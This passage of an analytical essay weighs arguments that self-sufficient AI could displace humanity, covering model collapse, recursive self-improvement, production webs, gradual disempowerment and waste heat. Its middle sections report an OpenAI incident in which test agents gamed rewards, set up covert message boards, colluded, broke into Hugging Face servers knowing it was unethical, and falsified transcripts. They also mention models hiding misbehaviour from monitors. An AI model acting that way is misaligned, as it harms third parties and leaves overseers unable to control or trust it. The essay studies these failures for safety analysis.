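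These models were tiny by current standards. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed body of good text, not of human writing in particular.

### Where the debate about model collapse stands

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term in 28 publications. Their paper, *Position*, shares several authors with the one on accumulating data. One definition counts any increase in error as collapse, while another requires the error to grow without limit. A series of models whose error levels off at 1.6 times the original has collapsed by the first definition but not by the second.

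In one of the original experiments with language models, the error rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the error levelled off even without the original data. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions are unrealistic because developers are unlikely to throw away all their earlier data, but they regard the loss of rare information as a real threat.

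*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows mathematically that training on a mixture of real and artificial data generally does some lasting damage unless the artificial share shrinks towards zero, and that the damage can be worse in larger models. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), an artificial share of just 0.1% can stop further data from improving the model. This is compatible with the result on accumulating data, since an error can stay bounded without falling further. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) adds that keeping earlier data prevents collapse in well-behaved models, but that some models collapse severely anyway.

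By 2026, researchers were mainly trying to establish how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on artificial data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that enough human data can prevent it, but that small fixed shares don't, and that the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the standard remedy is to keep the training data anchored in real human data.

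Model collapse partly supports Landry and Ellen's argument, because AI systems' output changes their surroundings in a way that damages later systems, and no individual model can prevent this. But the loop makes the affected models less useful, so developers have a commercial reason to correct it. Landry and Ellen's argument requires an unplanned effect that instead helps the components spread.

A self-sufficient AI would receive no new writing from people, but its models would not necessarily collapse. It could keep its old data and add new measurements of the world, which would correct errors about anything it measured.

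### Rewards that strengthen side effects

Reinforcement learning can produce a loop in which a behaviour's side effect helps the behaviour spread. If an unwanted action raises the score a grading program gives the model, training makes that action more common.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a feedback loop among AI systems. OpenAI had trained an internal research model to work persistently on long tasks and to collaborate with copies of itself. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible to complete as intended because a file was missing or a tool did not work. One agent (a copy of the model that uses a computer to carry out a task) had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a time stamp that the website did not allow.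 It took control of the machine, changed the time, and also received a reward.

OpenAI later examined the written reasoning of its models in millions of past runs. Cheating and attempts to probe computer systems outside the task had become more common during the training that produced the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, had risen sharply.

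The grading program measured only whether the agents had completed their tasks, so it could not penalise what they did along the way. The developers' training method rewarded the harmful trait, so in terms of Price's equation, redesign was spreading it.

However, the side effect was detectable, since OpenAI had the records and could measure the trend once it knew what to look for. This makes the case weaker evidence for Ellen's claim that control systematically misses some effects. But searching the written reasoning works only as long as models write down what they are doing. In the training experiment that Lo and Zhao cite, models under strong pressure learned to hide their misbehaviour from that kind of check.

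### Risks that appear only among many agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people do not want them to. The paper also describes factors that make these failures more likely. One is destabilising dynamics, which includes feedback loops, chaos and sudden shifts from one pattern of behaviour to another. Landry and Ellen's argument fits best under this factor, because it does not require the components to share a goal or even have one. The flash crash also involved destabilising dynamics.

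*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that tests of a single agent cannot predict these failures. Suppose every agent in a company passes its work to ten others, and each recipient catches 80% of the errors it receives. Each error then leads to two more, so the loop gain is 2. If the agents caught 95%, the gain would be 0.5 and errors would die out. Errors would also die out if the agents still caught 80% but each passed its work to only four others, because the gain would be 0.8. A tester who knew only that an agent caught 80% of errors therefore could not say whether the group was safe.

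### How agents in a test formed a group

The largest unplanned loop among AI agents for which detailed records are public occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone without internet access. The agents used a shared internal store of software packages, and some found a way to leave messages for one another there.

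*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Most of the agents that looked for help had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI reports that the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved. These make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

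The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when one agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas.

| Time | Agents taking part | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| After 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
| By the end of 13 July | About 1,200 | Over 70,000, including files |

During the first three hours, the number of agents doubled about every half hour. Over the next three hours, it rose by less than half. Many more joined when OpenAI started more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. The group could attract agents that OpenAI had already started, but its growth depended on people starting more.

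One agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and some of those passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. The agents also developed conventions for stopping or vetoing one another's actions, but these conventions sometimes failed.

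### How the attack on Hugging Face spread

The group mainly aimed to fool the program that scored the test. The agents assumed that this program would check how they had reached their answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, it did not, so much of this effort was based on a mistake. The agents turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for information about the scoring.

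On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed the result on the message board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Their findings attracted more agents, who produced more findings. About 700 agents took part. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in to help the group.

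OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. On the night of 11 to 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, because so many agents were unlikely to have used up their computing budgets at once. Activity had already fallen sharply by 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

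OpenAI had still not connected the attack with its own agents when Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It detected suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July. The next day, it found evidence of the connection, informed Hugging Face and began to contain the agents. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

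Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, an automatic alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

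On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared software store. OpenAI took it offline the following day and then replaced it, which erased the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day. The company says the leaders responsible for its response did not yet understand the significance of the message boards.

Erasing the messages did not change the trained model, so the tendency to write them remained. OpenAI found that agents had learned to use improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced the habit. The research model had also trained while the earlier message board was available. This is an external feedback loop of the kind that concerns Landry and Ellen, because the agents' effects on their surroundings shaped later agents.

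What agents learned could also persist in their shared environment. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain control of the software store.

People also responded far too slowly for the early growth rate. Under the limit of 1.44 doubling times, a proportional correction would have had to arrive within about 45 minutes of a change, but OpenAI's containment began more than eleven days after the first request on the main board. A crude action could still work. The sudden shutdown on 12 July removed the coordinators without anyone needing to understand what they were doing.

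### How reliable the investigations are

OpenAI's report is the company's account of its own failure, though it contains many embarrassing details. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could remove confidential information from their report. OpenAI also limited their questions to a period ending on 13 July, so they did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

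Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model was one of the two involved in the incident, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The researchers caught several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the examples the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different attempts. Either way, the agents' efforts illustrate a problem for any internal control loop, because a controller needs measurements that the parts it controls cannot alter.

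The number of agents and messages is still fairly certain, because the investigators had a copy of the main message board. They traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of those transcripts were missing small parts, so the investigators estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of that activity.

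### What kept these loops within bounds

The incident supports the first part of Landry and Ellen's argument better than a thought experiment could. OpenAI had designed the agents to work separately, but they formed a group that could do things no single agent was likely to do. The effects of earlier agents also helped shape later ones. For more than two months, nobody with the authority to stop the process understood it.

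It is much weaker evidence that control was impossible. The warning signs were visible, and staff traced one of them to the right test almost two weeks before the attack. Stopping the test would probably have prevented this attack, even if it had left the model's habits unchanged. The failure resembles the 2003 blackout, when other companies phoned FirstEnergy with information that its operators did not use.

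The agents also ran without many of the usual safeguards, because OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do. In later experiments, the company found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into computer systems during the test. A reduction that large could bring the gain of such a loop well below one. But these are OpenAI's own preliminary results, and they do not show how a large group would behave if its members could still communicate.

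None of the loops in software maintained the hardware it ran on. The bank's model and the language models trained on their own output needed people to collect data and start each round of training. The agents at OpenAI could take over other computers, but people had built those computers, continued to supply them with power, and could shut down the agents without their cooperation. Ellen could reply that his argument concerns AI systems for which this is no longer true, and that the agents' willingness to help one another against the rules is a bad sign for any plan to have an AI police its own parts. The second point is a fair inference about these agents but not about every possible design, because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate and to keep trying, and had accidentally rewarded them for breaking out of their tasks.

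## Whether AI production could sustain itself and change the environment

The OpenAI agents that broke into computers could not have built a computer. Landry and Ellen's feedback loop requires AI systems to supply their own hardware, electricity and repairs. That industry would then have to grow until the Earth was no longer suitable for people.

### What a self-sufficient AI would have to run

A self-sufficient AI would need power stations and repair crews as well as the mines and factories that Ellen lists in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. Machines already do much of the routine work, but in 2026 people still run all of them.

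| Need | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Driverless trucks haul ore at some large mines | Plan the mine and repair the trucks |
| Chemicals | Control loops hold temperature and pressure steady | Inspect the plant and replace worn pipes and valves |
| Chips | Overhead carriers move silicon wafers between machines | Install and maintain the machines and trace defects |
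| Electricity | Automatic controls match supply to demand | Build and repair power stations and lines |
| Data centres | Software moves work away from failed computers | Replace failed parts and maintain the cooling |

An AI that could do nearly all of this would still depend on people. For example, one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and each machine contains about 100,000 parts. If an automated industry could make 99% of those parts, it would still need people to make the other thousand once any stockpile of spares ran out.

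The industry must also replace itself before it wears out. Suppose a complete set of mines, factories and power stations lasts 20 years. If it builds a copy of itself every 10 years, it leaves two copies in its lifetime, so the loop gain is 2 and the industry grows. If each copy takes 25 years, the gain is 0.8 and the industry slowly disappears. Nobody can measure this gain yet, because no industry of this kind runs without people.

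### How strong the research loop is

AI already helps with one part of its own production, the research that leads to better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether this loop could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing hardware, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

Better algorithms make a model more capable for the same amount of computing, and a more capable model helps researchers find better algorithms. Economists measure the strength of each step as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the gain of the whole loop:

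gain = return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability

The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. By the paper's figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a 4.5-point improvement at least doubles research effort. The paper puts this threshold at about 15% more research effort per point.

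Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model the company released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a loop gain of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though they seem to be strengthening.

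This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that labour is only one input to research, so making researchers more productive raises total research effort by a smaller proportion. In a separate survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Doubling productivity would imply a gain of only 0.28.

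However, one estimate listed in the paper puts recent algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the gain to about 1.2 if nothing else changed. Research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would lower the gain again. The calculation is too rough to rule out a gain above one, and the paper does not claim that it does.

A gain below one can still speed up progress a great deal. By the feedback formula, a steady gain of 0.56 would eventually raise the rate of progress to about 2.3 times what people and hardware would achieve without the loop.

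Cunningham and colleagues also cite figures that AI companies have published about themselves. These suggest heavy use of AI in research, but none directly measures the loop's gain.

| Self-reported figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's engineers say AI makes them four times as productive | People can misjudge their own productivity |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | More code does not necessarily mean more progress |
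| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64% of comparisons of research decisions | A good decision is only one part of a research project |
| The share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to its internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months | The share may have been tiny at the start |

Even a gain above one might not last long. Suppose training a model has two stages that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one stage almost free, the total cost falls by almost half, but improving that stage further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Computing power could also run short, since OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. An AI system that generates experiment ideas a hundred times faster still has to wait for computers to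 run the experiments.

The paper also distinguishes narrow abilities, which improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which are useful across the economy. AI could become much better at optimising code without becoming much better at repairing a chemical plant, so the research feedback loop could run away while AI still depended on people for all its hardware.

A slower loop runs through hardware. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which help train better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model but leave measuring its strength to future work.

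### The production web

Faster research would improve AI software, but people would still own the mines and chip plants. They might hand over control of them without ever deciding to build a self-sufficient AI. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch published in 2021, describes how this could happen:

1. Companies use AI to do most of their management, because those that don't fall behind.
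2. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, until this "production web" can operate without any outside company.
3. Robots and software replace the remaining workers, who receive generous payments.
4. People enjoy cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that the companies have harmed anyone.
5. By the time people understand the danger, they depend on the companies' facilities and can't shut them down.
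6. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

In other versions of the story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves instead of losing their role, but the ending is always the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. Competition keeps it going, because when one company slows down, others take its customers. He therefore thinks that making each AI system safe would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

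As in Hendrycks's argument, selection here works mainly through competition, not through side effects that nobody has noticed.

One critic asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would take part in this. The company could automate just as fully, produce just as efficiently, and spend its profits on what its shareholders wanted, presumably including safe drinking water.

Protecting water costs money and benefits everyone, so companies that do it can grow more slowly than those that don't. Suppose half of all production belongs to companies that protect water and grow by 8% a year, while the other half grows by 10%. After 50 years, the protective companies' share would fall to about 29%. A law that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage, so the critic's objection succeeds if governments can still enforce such a law. In Critch's story they cannot, partly because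 countries with strict rules fall behind those with loose ones.

The fastest version of the story is less convincing. In it, a factory takes six hours to assemble and leads to five more each day. At that rate, factories covering a square kilometre each would fill all the land on Earth in under 11 days, but an advanced chip plant takes years to build. The slower versions are more realistic, and they leave people more time to notice and respond.

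### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might fail to use that time. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but that influence is harder to keep once nobody needs their work.

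If AI replaced most workers, people would earn less and have less to spend. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies could use their growing wealth to influence its laws. All of this could happen without any AI seizing power or suddenly becoming much more capable.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose that spending on what people want makes up 99% of the economy and grows by 2% a year, while spending on what AI systems need makes up 1% and grows by 10%. The two are equal after about 61 years, by which time spending on what people want has more than tripled. After a century, it has risen about sevenfold, but its share of the economy has fallen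 to 5%.

These people would be richer in most ways. But the Earth has a fixed amount of land, and AI companies could outbid them for it, as well as for energy and raw materials. Food could then become unaffordable even while the economy grew quickly. Businesses might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people use.

People watching wages might not see this coming. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before it is complete.

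*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who are losing their livelihoods could interrupt that advance by striking, voting for restrictions or blocking construction. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in America in the first three months of 2026.

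Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't, and a company can often build its data centre somewhere else. The rest of the supply chain is harder to move. If only a few countries can make the most advanced chip-making equipment, a refusal by one of them could slow production everywhere. People therefore still have ways to interrupt the process, but they would have to act before automation or new suppliers made their cooperation unnecessary.

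Under both accounts, people could lose control while machines still depended on them for some tasks. Neither account requires selection among hidden side effects or shows that the outcome is inevitable. But they help explain how a self-sufficient AI could arise, because companies might gradually automate every step for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Whether machines need a different planet

Landry and Ellen's argument also requires that machines' needs conflict with people's. Ellen gives the example of silicon chips, which are made and work best at temperatures that would kill a person. Making them takes temperatures above 1,400 °C, and they compute best when extremely cold, because cold wires resist electric current less.

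No single climate would suit both the furnaces that melt silicon and the computers that must stay cool. A planet hot enough to melt silicon would destroy every finished chip, so machines would need walls, insulation and cooling whatever the weather outside. Technicians already work near such furnaces, and many data centres run at temperatures people find comfortable.

Corrosion is a better example, because oxygen and moisture damage metal almost everywhere. But sealing a building is far easier than changing the atmosphere. A million factory halls of a million cubic metres each would contain about 280 million tonnes of oxygen, and the atmosphere contains about four million times as much. Selection would also favour sealing buildings, because a factory that seals its own building gets the whole benefit.

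Ellen writes that hardware would both tolerate and need a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can survive. But if a chip works equally well at 5 °C and 45 °C, warming its surroundings within that range doesn't improve its performance. Tolerance therefore gives an AI less reason to change the planet deliberately, and it weakens selection for AIs that do so. Tolerance is still dangerous because an AI with tolerant hardware would have little need of its own to stop the planet from warming.

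Local factories could still change the whole planet through their number and by-products, as cyanobacteria did by producing oxygen. People and machines may conflict because both use energy, land and fresh water, but machines would not need food or breathable air.

### How long before the heat matters

Almost all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of about 17%. Spread over the Earth's surface, the heat from the 2025 usage comes to about 0.0001 watts per square metre, far too little to affect the global climate.

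Continued growth at that rate would change this within a lifetime. One watt per square metre over the whole Earth is about 4.5 million TWh a year, or 9,200 times the 2025 figure. At 17% annual growth, data centres would reach it in just over 58 years. With the usual climate feedbacks, that much heat would eventually warm the planet by roughly three-quarters of a degree. Nine years later, the heat would have about the same effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

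| Year | Data centres' electricity use at constant growth | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 0.0001 watts per square metre |
| 2052 | About 31,000 TWh | All the electricity the world generates today |
| 2063 | About 170,000 TWh | All the energy people use today |
| 2084 | About 4.5 million TWh | 1 watt per square metre |
| 2093 | About 18 million TWh | 4 watts per square metre |

The growth rate comes from a single year, and the estimate is very sensitive to it. Reaching one watt per square metre would take about 96 years at 10% annual growth and 187 years at 5%.

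Electricity supply would probably slow this growth decades before the heat matters. To keep growing at this rate until 2052, data centres would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates, in addition to what everyone else uses. Companies would have to build the power stations, transmission lines and chip plants fast enough, and customers would have to pay for them.

If growth continued, the source of the electricity would determine what harmed people first. With fossil fuels, it would be carbon dioxide rather than waste heat. All the energy people use today releases only about 0.04 watts per square metre as heat, while the carbon dioxide they have added to the air traps about 2. Nuclear power would avoid most of the carbon dioxide but still add heat.

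Solar power would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but it would take up land. A solar panel might produce 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying one watt for every square metre of the Earth's surface would therefore take nearly 13 million square kilometres of panels, equal to about four-fifths of the world's cropland. Deserts could hold some of them, but a self-sufficient AI would not itself need farmland to be kept for crops.

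The calculation shows that steady growth could become dangerous within Landry's 500 years, even without unusual chemistry or hidden side effects. A single limit on energy use would address much of this danger, if someone could enforce it.

### Proposed ways to avoid the conflict

Besides restraining itself, a self-sufficient AI might avoid harming people by moving most of its industry off Earth. Machines don't need air, and there is plenty of sunlight and metal elsewhere in the solar system.

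Ellen compares expecting the AI to leave Earth with expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. The species can't decide anything as a group, and neither could the AI's components unless something coordinated them. Leaving also takes a lot of resources, so selection would favour those that stayed. If 99% of the machines left and the number remaining on Earth grew by 10% a year, it would return to its original level in about 48 years.

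This is a good argument against relying on a single departure. But the number of remaining machines would shrink if people, or the machines that left, kept removing slightly more than 9% of them each year. So Ellen's reply depends on showing that nobody could sustain that rate.

Another suggestion is for the AI to move to a material whose needs are closer to ours. Ellen replies that an AI made of living tissue would lack many of the abilities people expect of AI, and that the argument would still apply to anything made of standardised parts. He thinks those abilities depend on standardised parts because hardware can run exact copies of code only if it is chemically inert.

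DNA is a partial counterexample. Cells copy it very accurately in water at temperatures suitable for life, although far more slowly than a computer copies a file. Very accurate copying doesn't always require conditions hostile to life. No one knows whether a material like DNA could support a capable AI.

The reader who suggested other materials also proposed copying people's minds into computers, so that people could survive when their bodies could not. Ellen answered that a copy made from an imperfect scan would no longer be human. Even a perfect copy would not meet his definition of safety, which requires surroundings in which humans can survive.

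Mitchell Porter suggested that machines and living things could come to depend on each other, as species have often done. Ellen replied that those partnerships formed between living things, whereas a self-sufficient AI would separate from the human economy. Landry claims more generally that the interests of two beings stay aligned only to the extent that they get energy and materials from their surroundings in the same way.

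Landry's claim seems too strong. Two species that eat the same food often compete, while a bee and a flower benefit each other because their needs differ. Such a partnership lasts because each partner would suffer if the other disappeared.

A self-sufficient AI could, by definition, keep operating without people. Mutual dependence between people and AI is therefore a way to avoid building such an AI, but it can't make one safe once it exists. People could try to preserve this dependence by keeping control of a step that machines can't do without, such as making the most advanced chip-making equipment. Inspectors could monitor a few such factories much more easily than all the world's software. But any company that automated the step would gain an advantage, so a rule against automating it would have to apply to everyone.

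### Whether the argument would also doom people without AI

Much of Landry and Ellen's reasoning also applies to human societies. People can't foresee all the effects of their technology, competition rewards growth, and companies often leave others to deal with the damage they cause. If these facts made extinction inevitable, people would be doomed even without a self-sufficient AI.

Petillo accepts the comparison and cites climate change as an example. But he thinks people can still change course, because they depend on the living world and always need to protect it. AI hardware has different needs, so he expects this balance to break down once AI is advanced enough.

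Unlike people, the AI would not depend on the living world. This difference becomes the most important part of the argument, because it has to explain why people might survive their own growth but not that of machines. Incomplete control and selection can't explain this by themselves, since they affect human societies too.

Dependence on an environment also doesn't reliably prevent damage to it. For example, carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet long after people burn the fuel, so those who cause the damage often don't suffer most of it. People have known about the problem for decades without solving it.

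An AI would also depend on its surroundings in some ways. Chip plants need large amounts of very pure water, and hotter air makes computers more expensive to cool. These needs would limit its growth, but the limit could be well beyond what people can survive, because cooling can be added to a chip plant as temperatures rise but not to a field of wheat.
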